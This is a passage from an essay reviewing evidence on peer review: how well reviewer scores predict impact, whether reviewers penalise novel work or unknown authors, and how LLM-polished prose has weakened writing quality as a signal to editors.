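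The scores were most informative among the best applications. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants near the 10th percentile, which roughly doubled the average number. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. Clancy considers the doubling modest, arguing that a highly accurate panel's top choice might have been ten times as likely as an average one to produce such a paper.

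Clancy also describes a reanalysis by Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, which found that scores had no predictive value outside the top few percent. It compared raw citation counts, while Li and Agha compared proportional differences. Clancy prefers the proportional approach because a few grants with enormous citation counts can dominate a comparison of raw totals. In both analyses, panels show little ability to rank proposals in the middle of the range.

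Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejected its most promising applications, because funded grants with better scores tended to produce more influential work, but they had no data on rejected applications to test this. In 2009, economic stimulus money allowed the NIH to fund projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim found that a normally funded project had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers in their sample, compared with 4% for a stimulus project. The panels had ranked the two groups in the right order, but the projects they would have rejected still produced highly cited papers more than half as often.

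About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had scores worse than 50, and NIH staff had usually made an exception to fund them. These grants did better than expected from their scores, which suggests that someone who reads beyond the score can find some of a review panel's mistakes. Because the staff chose them individually, their success doesn't mean that poorly scored applications are generally better than they look.

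Rejected work is easier to track in economics, because economists often post drafts that other researchers can cite before publication. Card and DellaVigna had data on about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals. Clancy reports that papers with better referee recommendations were more likely to become very highly cited. He also reports that better recommendations predicted more citations even among papers the journals rejected, which the journals' prestige can't explain.

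Referees underestimated papers by prolific authors, at least as measured by citations. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, found that when two papers had equal referee ratings, the one by the more prolific author received more citations. Referees could have been holding well-known authors to a higher standard, or other economists could have been citing those authors too generously. A survey of specialists showed no sign of excessive citation, so Card and DellaVigna think that referees and editors were trying to support less prolific authors. Some of the papers that these journals rejected and that later did well therefore probably came from established economists who were held to a higher standard.

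### Why scores might seem useless among accepted papers

Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the papers' citations about seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation counts so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but did badly at identifying strong ones.

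The contrast may partly be a statistical effect called restriction of range. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, so the small differences between those scores can't explain much of the difference in citations, and other influences such as topic, timing and luck matter more. Rejected papers range from nearly acceptable to hopeless, so their scores vary more and can explain more of the difference in citations.

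It is possible to estimate the size of this effect. Let ρ be the correlation among all submissions, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores within a group divided by the standard deviation among all submissions. If the relationship between scores and citations is the same everywhere, the correlation within the group is:

*r* = *u*ρ / √(1 − ρ² + *u*²ρ²)

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the conference simply accepts the top 25%, and that ρ is 0.30. The formula then gives these results:

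| | Spread of scores (*u*) | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Rejected papers | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.22 ± 0.04 |

Restriction of range would make the scores look less useful among accepted papers even if reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well. It accounts for roughly 0.07 of the 0.17 gap. The rest could be chance, since the predicted figure for accepted papers is about two standard errors above the observed one, but it could also be that reviewers are worse at judging strong papers.

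NeurIPS's decision process could also widen the gap. Area chairs may accept a low-scoring paper because they see a strength that the reviewers missed, while a high-scoring paper can get in without one. The low-scoring papers that get in would then be unusually good in other ways, which would weaken the link between scores and citations among accepted papers.

Among rejected papers, the link between review scores and later citations may look stronger than it should. Better papers may have been published in more prestigious venues, which brought them extra citations. The 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace might also have changed the result in either direction.

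Teplitskiy and Bakanic found a similar lack of correlation among 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. According to Clancy, their explanation is that the referees weren't trying to predict influence and mostly commented on the soundness of the argument or gave general impressions. But these were also all accepted papers, and 167 is a small sample for detecting a weak relationship. Li and Agha's results suggest that reviewers can sometimes distinguish among top candidates, since NIH scores were most informative for that group.

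Luck limits how well any review score can identify important papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that a second committee would change about half of the list of accepted papers, so a conference with a fixed number of places is bound to reject some important papers that another committee would have accepted.

NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 also said whether each paper could have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers correlated weakly with later citations (0.16), while their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence think this is because clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier for other researchers to use and cite.

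## Do reviewers mark down unorthodox work and unknown authors?

Much of the disagreement between reviewers looks random, so a paper rejected by one journal may be accepted by the next. But if most reviewers give lower scores to unusual ideas or unfamiliar names, resubmitting the paper or adding reviewers won't help much.

### Novel grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on novelty at an American medical school that had invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it, so neither reputation nor discussion could affect the 2,130 scores.

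To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. A proposal counted as more novel if a larger share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, and the gap came mostly from the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), puts the penalty at about seven places in a ranking of 150 for each standard deviation of novelty.

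The penalty for novelty does not prove bias, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They adjusted for topic, length and the author's publication record, but could do so only for the 689 scores given to proposals from within the university. They concede that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores would be correct. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty.

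Random assignment does support their other main finding, that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. The gap was just as large for novel proposals as for ordinary ones, so a novel proposal that reaches a specialist is likely to lose points both for its novelty and for being close to the reviewer's expertise.

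### Novel papers at journals

Journals seem to favour novel work. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical science journals. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

Their measure of novelty uses the journals in a paper's reference list. For every pair of those journals, they counted how many papers published that year cited both. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping each journal's total the same, to see how many papers would cite both by chance. The score for a pair is:

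*z* = (actual number − number expected by chance) / standard deviation of the chance number

As an invented example, suppose a paper cites four neuroscience journals and one materials science journal, which makes ten pairs.

- Six pairs join two neuroscience journals. By chance, 100 papers would cite both, with a standard deviation of 10, but 600 do. The score is (600 − 100)/10 = 50, so the pairing is very common.
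- Four pairs join a neuroscience journal to the materials journal. By chance, 200 papers would cite both, with a standard deviation of 15, but only 50 do. The score is (50 − 200)/15 = −10, so the pairing is atypical.

Teplitskiy and colleagues measure a paper's conventionality by the median of its scores and its novelty by the 10th percentile, where a lower score means more novelty. This paper's median is 50 and its 10th percentile is −10, so it is both conventional and novel. Journals were more likely to accept papers with that combination. The acceptance rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for the most conventional fifth of papers than for the least conventional fifth, a much larger advantage than novelty gave, although *Cell* was more likely to accept less conventional papers.

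The data have a serious gap. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly had to calculate novelty from published versions, which excludes about half of the papers *Cell* rejected, and they could use only 6,785 of 44,350 submissions to the physical science journals. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 novel and 1,000 ordinary papers and accepts 100 of each. If 600 of the rejected ordinary papers later appear elsewhere but only 400 of the novel ones do, the data will show acceptance rates of 14% for ordinary papers and 20% for novel ones, even though the journal accepted 10% of each. For some *Cell* submissions, they could measure novelty from the original manuscript, and it still predicted acceptance, so they doubt that the missing papers severely distorted the results.

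### Late recognition

Novel papers that do get published may have to wait for recognition. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001 over 15 years. It used a stricter measure of novelty, which counts a pair of journals only if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both. A new pair gets more weight if other papers rarely cite the two journals alongside the same third journals. On this measure, 89% of the papers scored zero. The invented neuroscience paper would also score zero, because 50 papers had already made the same connection.

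One paper that scored highly, by Denk and Horstmann in 2004, described putting a slicing machine inside an electron microscope to photograph brain tissue layer by layer. It cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. All nine paired *Nature Materials* with a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The method later became important for mapping connections between neurons, but the paper did not reach the most cited 1% in biology until 2012.

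Wang and colleagues call a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1% of its field. After 15 years, such papers had 57% higher odds than papers with no new pairs of being among the most cited 1%. In the first two years after publication, however, they were less likely to be in that group. They also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth. Their success came from citations in other fields. In their own field, they were no more likely than other papers to be among the most cited.

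This delay affects any study that uses early citations to judge whether a rejection was a mistake, because a novel paper may seem correctly rejected for several years. It also gives journals a reason to avoid novelty, since impact factors depend on citations in a paper's first two years. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Wang and colleagues suspect that leading journals resist such work, but they had no data on rejections, so the papers' authors may have chosen to submit to lower-impact journals.

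### Why did the proposals do worse than the papers?

A likely reason is that a finished paper has results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers favour surprising ideas in papers but not in proposals. Suppose a surprising idea has a 10% chance of being right and would be worth 5 if right, while a safe idea has an 80% chance and would be worth 1. As proposals, their expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so a reviewer would prefer the safe idea. Now suppose an experiment supports each idea with a likelihood ratio of 18. The surprising idea's chance rises to 67% and the safe one's to 99%, so their expected values become about 3.3 and 1, and the same reviewer would prefer the surprising idea.

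Capecchi's experience with the NIH fits this account, since the panel that had refused his idea praised it once he had evidence. But journals receive papers only from projects that got far enough to produce evidence. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. Journals could therefore welcome every novel paper they receive while funders stop many others from being written. Teplitskiy himself says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) that novel ideas may still be at a disadvantage at earlier stages.

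Editors also explain part of the difference, because the grant experiment had only reviewers, while most of the journals' preference for novelty came from editors. *Cell*'s editors were 14.5 points more likely to send the most novel fifth of papers to reviewers than the least novel fifth. Among papers with equally good reviews, they accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often. Reviewers across the journals showed no strong preference, although those at the physical science journals slightly favoured novelty. The editors' preference does not explain why the grant reviewers penalised novelty.

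Neither study found that reviewers disagreed more about novel work. We would expect more disagreement if novel ideas tended to have a few passionate supporters and many sceptics, like Paper A in the earlier example. At least by these measures, a wide spread of scores is a poor way to find novel work.

### Unusual combinations and unorthodox claims

All three measures detect new combinations of existing topics or literatures, but they barely detect work that rejects a field's assumptions. A paper arguing that dark matter doesn't exist would probably cite the same astronomy journals as one that assumes it does, so the two could get the same novelty score. By contrast, Denk and Horstmann's paper, which combined two existing machines, scored in the top 1% of its field without requiring biologists to give up any theory.

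Boudreau and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists resist work outside the accepted framework of their field, which he called a paradigm. A new pair of keywords is only a rough sign of such work, because a proposal to test an existing drug on a rare disease could contain several new pairs and still be orthodox.

The evidence on openly unorthodox claims is much thinner. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention authors' reports that papers challenging existing views attract more criticism and are harder to publish, but those authors may not be neutral judges of their own reviews. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* (1982), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong drew on a review of research on journals to write a sarcastic "author's formula" for getting published, which includes not challenging existing beliefs and not obtaining surprising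 results.

A fair test would need pairs of papers with equally good methods and evidence, one supporting the accepted view and the other opposing it. Reviewers could still reasonably ask for more evidence from the opposing paper, because the accepted view usually has a lot of earlier evidence behind it. The test would have to distinguish asking for more evidence from refusing to consider the claim at all.

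### The same paper under different names

Bias against unknown authors is easier to test for, because a researcher can change the name on a paper and leave everything else alone. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci did this in a study published in 1982. They took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious psychology departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it. According to the summary in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017), editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals reviewed the other nine and rejected eight, often for serious flaws in their methods.

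Armstrong thought bias against unknown authors was the best explanation, but Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under prestigious names for comparison, so nobody knows how many of those the journals would have rejected. These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection, the journals would reject at least eight of them 44% of the time without any bias. If a published article had a 50% chance of getting in again, as at NeurIPS, they would reject eight or more only 2% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence of either bias or very inconsistent reviewing, but we can't tell which.

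Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran a much better experiment in *Nobel and novice*, using a single finance paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, wrote the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at the same institute, so its prestige could not affect the comparison. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, and 534 people returned reports. The table shows the 313 reports from reviewers who saw no name in the invitation.

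| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Suppose the paper survives only if neither of two independent reviewers recommends rejection. Its chances would be about 12% under Inoua's name, 27% with no name and 60% under Smith's.

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the paper's organisation and to its figures and tables. A reviewer might reasonably trust a laureate more on points that are hard to check, but reviewers could judge these features for themselves. The higher ratings look more like a halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone improves every specific rating.

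The penalty for being unknown may be smaller in practice. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. The experiment also used only one paper and two authors, one of them exceptionally famous. Names can also suggest nationality or ethnicity, and this design can't separate those influences from fame.

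### Famous authors at a conference

Tomkins and colleagues tested how seeing authors' names affected reviews of the 500 papers submitted to WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the names and two who could not. The researchers controlled for paper quality using the scores from the reviewers who could not see the names.

Showing reviewers the authors' names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. For a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive recommendation, the chance would rise to about 35%, 35% and 41%, respectively.

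These figures may be too high. Conference reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and those who could see names favoured papers from top universities and companies. A famous author's reviewers may therefore have been people who already liked that author's work. The adjustment for quality is also imperfect, because it relies on only two reviews by people who could not see the names. If famous authors write better papers and those reviewers' scores capture only part of the difference, the rest will look like favouritism. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) examines how these problems affect the test. From 2018, WSDM hid authors' names from all its reviewers.

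Other experiments give mixed results. In one by Rebecca Blank, described by Tomkins and colleagues, 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* were randomly assigned to named or anonymous review. Authors from the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way. Those from middling institutions did better when reviewers could see their names. So did authors outside academia, the opposite of what a simple bias against outsiders would predict. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports only weak effects. Card and DellaVigna found signs that economics referees hold prolific authors to a higher standard. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments are scarce, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

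### Borderline papers at ICLR

Anonymous review doesn't always hide who wrote a paper. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers and area chairs but lets authors post preprints under their own names before the decision. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores were close to the acceptance threshold, where the area chair's judgement matters most. They could identify authors' institutions only from 2021 onwards.

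They split the data into two parts and compared papers with the same reviewer scores. Papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one part and 1.6 points lower in the other. That is 5 to 16 fewer acceptances per 1,000 borderline papers, which is small compared with the differences between committees at NeurIPS. Reviewers' scores showed no reliable difference by institution, so the gap arose when area chairs made their decisions.

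Nearly all of the gap came from papers with a preprint that revealed who wrote them. The gap was 3.4 points for these papers and 0.2 points for the rest. This suggests that some area chairs knew who had written a paper and took it into account. They could have come across the preprint in their ordinary reading, without looking for it. But authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in other ways.

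Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether chance alone could explain the gap by randomly shuffling the institution labels and checking how often a gap as large appeared. The results for 2019–2025 did not pass this test. They had set aside the 2026 conference as a fresh check, and its gap of 2.8 points did pass.

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked whether area chairs were demanding more from outsiders. If so, outsiders' accepted papers should later do better than other accepted papers with the same scores, because only the strongest would have met the higher standard. Outsiders' rejected papers should also do better than other rejected papers. The team checked citations, novelty, how far a paper displaced earlier work, and where rejected papers eventually appeared, and found no sign of a higher standard for outsiders. The outsiders' papers received fewer citations, whether ICLR had accepted or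 rejected them.

This doesn't rule out bias by the area chairs. Papers from famous institutions may attract more citations because more people notice them, which could hide the effects of a higher bar for other papers. Ibrahim and colleagues also couldn't trace about 30% of the rejected papers.

### When an accurate prior is unfair

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that area chairs may be practising statistical discrimination, judging an individual partly by the average of a group. This differs from setting a higher bar for outsiders, as an area chair would by accepting papers from top institutions if they have at least a 50% chance of being good but requiring 60% from everyone else. With a higher bar, the weakest accepted papers from outsiders will be better than the weakest from top institutions, and a study of later outcomes could detect the difference.

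Now suppose the chair requires every paper to have at least a 50% chance of being good, but starts with a lower estimate, or prior, for outsiders. An outsider's paper needs stronger evidence to reach 50%. If the prior is accurate, the weakest papers accepted from each group are equally likely to be good, so their later outcomes will look the same.

An area chair who relies on an accurate prior can still treat individuals badly. Suppose 1,000 borderline papers come from top institutions and 1,000 from elsewhere, and that 520 of the first group and 480 of the second are good. If the chair knows only which group each paper belongs to, and accepts any paper that is more likely than not to be good, they will accept every paper from a top institution and reject all the others. This rule makes the right decision 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the chair ignored institution, but it rejects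 480 good papers from elsewhere and accepts 480 bad ones from top institutions. Real area chairs have other evidence, so the gap in acceptance rates at ICLR is far smaller.

The outsider can do little about this, because nothing in the paper changes where its author works. The prior can also be self-fulfilling. If rejection sends outsiders' papers to less prominent venues, where fewer people read and cite them, their group's record will look worse to the next area chair. Ibrahim and colleagues found that rejected papers by outsiders ended up at lower-ranked venues than the extent of their revisions would predict.

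A prior matters less when the reader has more evidence. Suppose an editor believes that 50% of papers from known authors are sound, but only 10% of those from unknown authors. If a quick look turns up favorable evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability that the paper is sound rises to 75% for a known author and 25% for an unknown one, and the editor may well stop reading the unknown author's paper. If a careful reading produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the probabilities rise to 99% and 92%. An unknown author with a sound paper is therefore at the greatest disadvantage when the editor only skims it.

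## Which features of presentation make work look competent, and what has AI done to them?

An editor who skims a paper mainly sees its presentation, such as the prose, equations and technical vocabulary. Psychologists have tested whether such features raise people's opinion of research even when they add nothing to it.

### Meaningless equations and irrelevant brain scans

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. Each participant read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about job seekers with criminal records, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction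 times. Neither abstract was about sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation didn't correspond to anything in the text.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
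| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 |

Experience reading research didn't seem to help. The equation impressed people who had read more than 100 reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training may have helped, but Eriksson points out that the experiment didn't test this directly, and the 16 people with medical degrees are too few to support conclusions about doctors. The participants' reaction was also somewhat reasonable, because abstracts rarely have room to define symbols and a charitable reader could assume the full paper explained the equation.

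In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran a similar test with neuroscience. They gave people good or bad explanations of psychological findings and asked how satisfying they were. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants saw a version that also attributed the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

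*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises results showing that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience.

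Väth and colleagues then repeated the test online with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Again, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among the less expert, but experts were not detectably better than anyone else at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave the bad ones a 2 or a 3.

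The effect also varies a lot with the material. Väth and colleagues had used the frontal lobe example in a lecture course since 2008. Among 887 students, the added neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople.

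The evidence on other surface cues is mixed. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people prefer longer explanations. However, Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the popular claim that pictures of brains are unduly persuasive. Three preregistered experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) failed to reproduce a related effect, in which explanations are more appealing when they include irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry terms in a biology explanation.

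None of these experiments used referees judging whole manuscripts in their own field. They are more relevant to an editor or area chair working outside their specialty, who has the same difficulty as Eriksson's social scientists.

Two hoaxes are better known than any of the experiments. In 1996, the journal *Social Text* published a deliberately nonsensical article by the physicist Alan Sokal. In 2005, students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates meaningless computer science papers with graphs and references, and a conference accepted one of them without reviewing it. The hoaxes prove that nonsense can get through, but they had no control group. Nobody sent *Social Text* the same article in plain words or under an unknown name, so we can't tell how much its acceptance depended on its style and how much on the editors' pleasure at hearing from a physicist.

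### Why good prose used to be informative

Good prose was evidence about the author, though never proof that the result was sound. Ginsparg's filter at arXiv probably worked because style reflects how much of a field's work an author has read. An author who has read a lot of that work is also more likely to know which ideas have already failed.

Polishing a paper takes hours, and an author who spends hours on the sentences has probably spent some on the calculations too. The work of writing can also expose mistakes, and Tao thought it would have exposed Deolalikar's.

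A language model can produce polished prose in the style of a field for an author who hasn't read the literature or spent hours on the writing. An author who lets it do the writing also loses the chance to discover a mistake while trying to explain a step. The model may point out the mistake, but it may also write a fluent sentence that hides it.

### Two million preprints

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this change. It draws on 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

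To detect AI use, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. This gave them word frequencies for both human and AI writing. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 4% of the sentences in a large batch of new abstracts, about a quarter of all the sentences in the batch are probably AI-written, because 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%.

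The actual method uses many words at once. For each abstract, it finds the share of AI-written sentences, α, that makes the observed words most likely, by maximising

Σ log[(1 − α)P(*x*ᵢ) + αQ(*x*ᵢ)]

Here P(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of the words in sentence *i* if a human wrote it, and Q(*x*ᵢ) is the probability if an AI did. Kusumegi and colleagues counted a paper as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1.

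They then compared authors' monthly output before and after their first AI-assisted paper with that of similar authors who had none. They left out papers in core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the other authors. The increases they highlight ranged from 23.7%, on arXiv among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3%, on bioRxiv among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

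These increases look smaller when counted in papers. A separate estimate for arXiv put the increase at 0.83 papers a year, for authors who had averaged 2.38 in 2022. AI may not have caused all of it. Someone starting a productive year has more papers for the detector to flag, so the first flagged paper may partly mark the start of a busy period.

### When complex writing became a bad sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at how the writing in an abstract related to the paper's later success. They measured complexity by reversing a standard readability score, the Flesch Reading Ease score:

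complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34. Lengthening the sentences to 25 words would add 5 points, and lengthening the words to an average of 2.0 syllables would add 17.

Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, but among them more complexity went with a lower chance of publication. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024.

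Word choice seems to account for most of the reversal, because sentence length alone showed a much weaker pattern. Promotional words showed the reversal too, since using more of them was associated with a better chance of publication in human-written papers but a worse chance in AI-assisted ones. They made up 1.64% of the words in AI-assisted arXiv abstracts and 0.97% in the others.

A plausible explanation is that long technical words in a human-written abstract may show that the author knows the field, while in an AI-assisted abstract they may mostly show how much of the writing the author left to the model. People who leave nearly all of the writing to the model may also have put less work into the research.

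### AI-assisted or just AI-sounding?

The detector only detects AI assistance that leaves traces in the abstract. An author who thoroughly rewrites a model's draft will probably be counted as unassisted, so the reversal may mostly apply to people who used AI carelessly.

Detectors also disagree about individual papers. On a sample of arXiv papers, the estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector. With another detector, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.30, depending on the archive. A single abstract also contains very little evidence. In the invented example, an eight-sentence abstract written entirely by AI would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of not containing the telltale word. Tracking many words helps, but the method is much better suited to comparing thousands of papers than to accusing one author.

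Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science. But publication is an even less reliable measure of scientific quality here than in the earlier studies of rejection, because the editors and referees had read the language too. If they disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT, they would have rejected more of the papers that had a lot of it, even if the science was equally good. The ICLR scores have the same problem. The study is good evidence that complex writing stopped being a favourable sign in AI-sounding papers, but weaker evidence that the research was worse.

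Some of the papers counted as unpublished may also have been published later. Those posted in early 2024 had only a few months to be published, though the reversal remained after Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for field and month of posting. The data also end in June 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Authors can now get prose that is harder to recognise as AI-written, and much more help with the research itself.

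### The 1,000 submissions again

Suppose the first sign in the earlier example is fluent professional prose, found in 80% of the 5 good papers and 10% of the 995 weak ones. AI then makes such prose more common among the weak papers, while the good papers stay the same.

| Share of weak papers with fluent prose | 10% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with fluent prose | 103.5 | 800 | 899.5 |
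| Chance that a fluent paper is good | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Chance that a clumsy paper is good | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

At 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1. An editor who reads only fluent papers will read 800 and find 4 good ones, the same number they would expect from 800 random papers. At 90%, a clumsy paper is about twice as likely to be good as a fluent one. If editors started favoring clumsy papers, that difference wouldn't last, because authors can ask a model for clumsy prose too.

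Editors who keep requiring fluent prose after it has stopped distinguishing good papers from bad will miss some good papers. Suppose an editor also has a second, independent sign that still works, appearing in 80% of good papers and 10% of the rest, as fluency once did. When both signs worked, 24% of the papers that had both were good. Now an editor who requires both reads about 83 papers, of which 3.2, or 3.9%, are good. Requiring only the second sign means reading more papers, but the success rate is the same and the editor finds 4 good papers instead of 3.2.

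### Falling back on pedigree

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may give more weight to the author's reputation and institution. This could happen even if no editor became more snobbish. Suppose the editor in the earlier example, who expects more of known authors than of unknown ones, reads on when a paper has at least a 40% chance of being sound.

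| | Known author | Unknown author |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before looking at the paper | 50% | 10% |
| After seeing good prose, when its likelihood ratio was 8 | 89% | 47% |
| After seeing good prose, now that its ratio is 1 | 50% | 10% |

The editor used to read both well-written papers but now reads only the one by the known author. Good prose was one of the few favourable signs available to people without a job at the right institution, and it no longer helps them.

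Kusumegi and colleagues predicted this but didn't measure it. Ibrahim and colleagues found a larger gap between top institutions and the rest at ICLR in 2026 than in earlier years. This fits the prediction, but a single conference can't establish a trend, and the gap could have grown for other reasons.

Prose was a less fair test for researchers writing in a second language, though. Writing equally well took them more work, so their clumsy English was weaker evidence of careless research. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language proficiency and writing style appeared to influence human reviewers. If reviewers were rejecting sound papers for their English, AI editing should prevent some of those rejections.

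Better English could therefore help an author whose reviewers will read the whole paper, even though it no longer helps to get the paper read. Large increases in output among authors at Asian institutions suggest that AI has made it easier to write papers in a second language. It is not yet clear whether AI also helps get those papers accepted, but early evidence from one journal is discouraging.

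### Do readers now hold AI-sounding prose against authors?

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. In an independent evaluation, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human-written texts as AI-generated. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and papers with heavily AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of the increase.

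They report that the journal rejected nearly all of the AI-driven writing, much of it at the deputy editor's first screening. Newcomers to the field and teams from institutions outside the English-speaking world were the most likely to use AI for writing, but it did not help them in review and may have hurt them.

The rejections could reflect a penalty for AI-sounding prose, or editors could simply have been rejecting weak papers. Selective journals also reject most submissions, so "nearly all" needs to be compared with the rejection rate for human-written papers. If a journal accepted 8% of human-written submissions and 2% of AI-written ones, it would reject nearly all of both, but the human-written papers would be four times as likely to be accepted.

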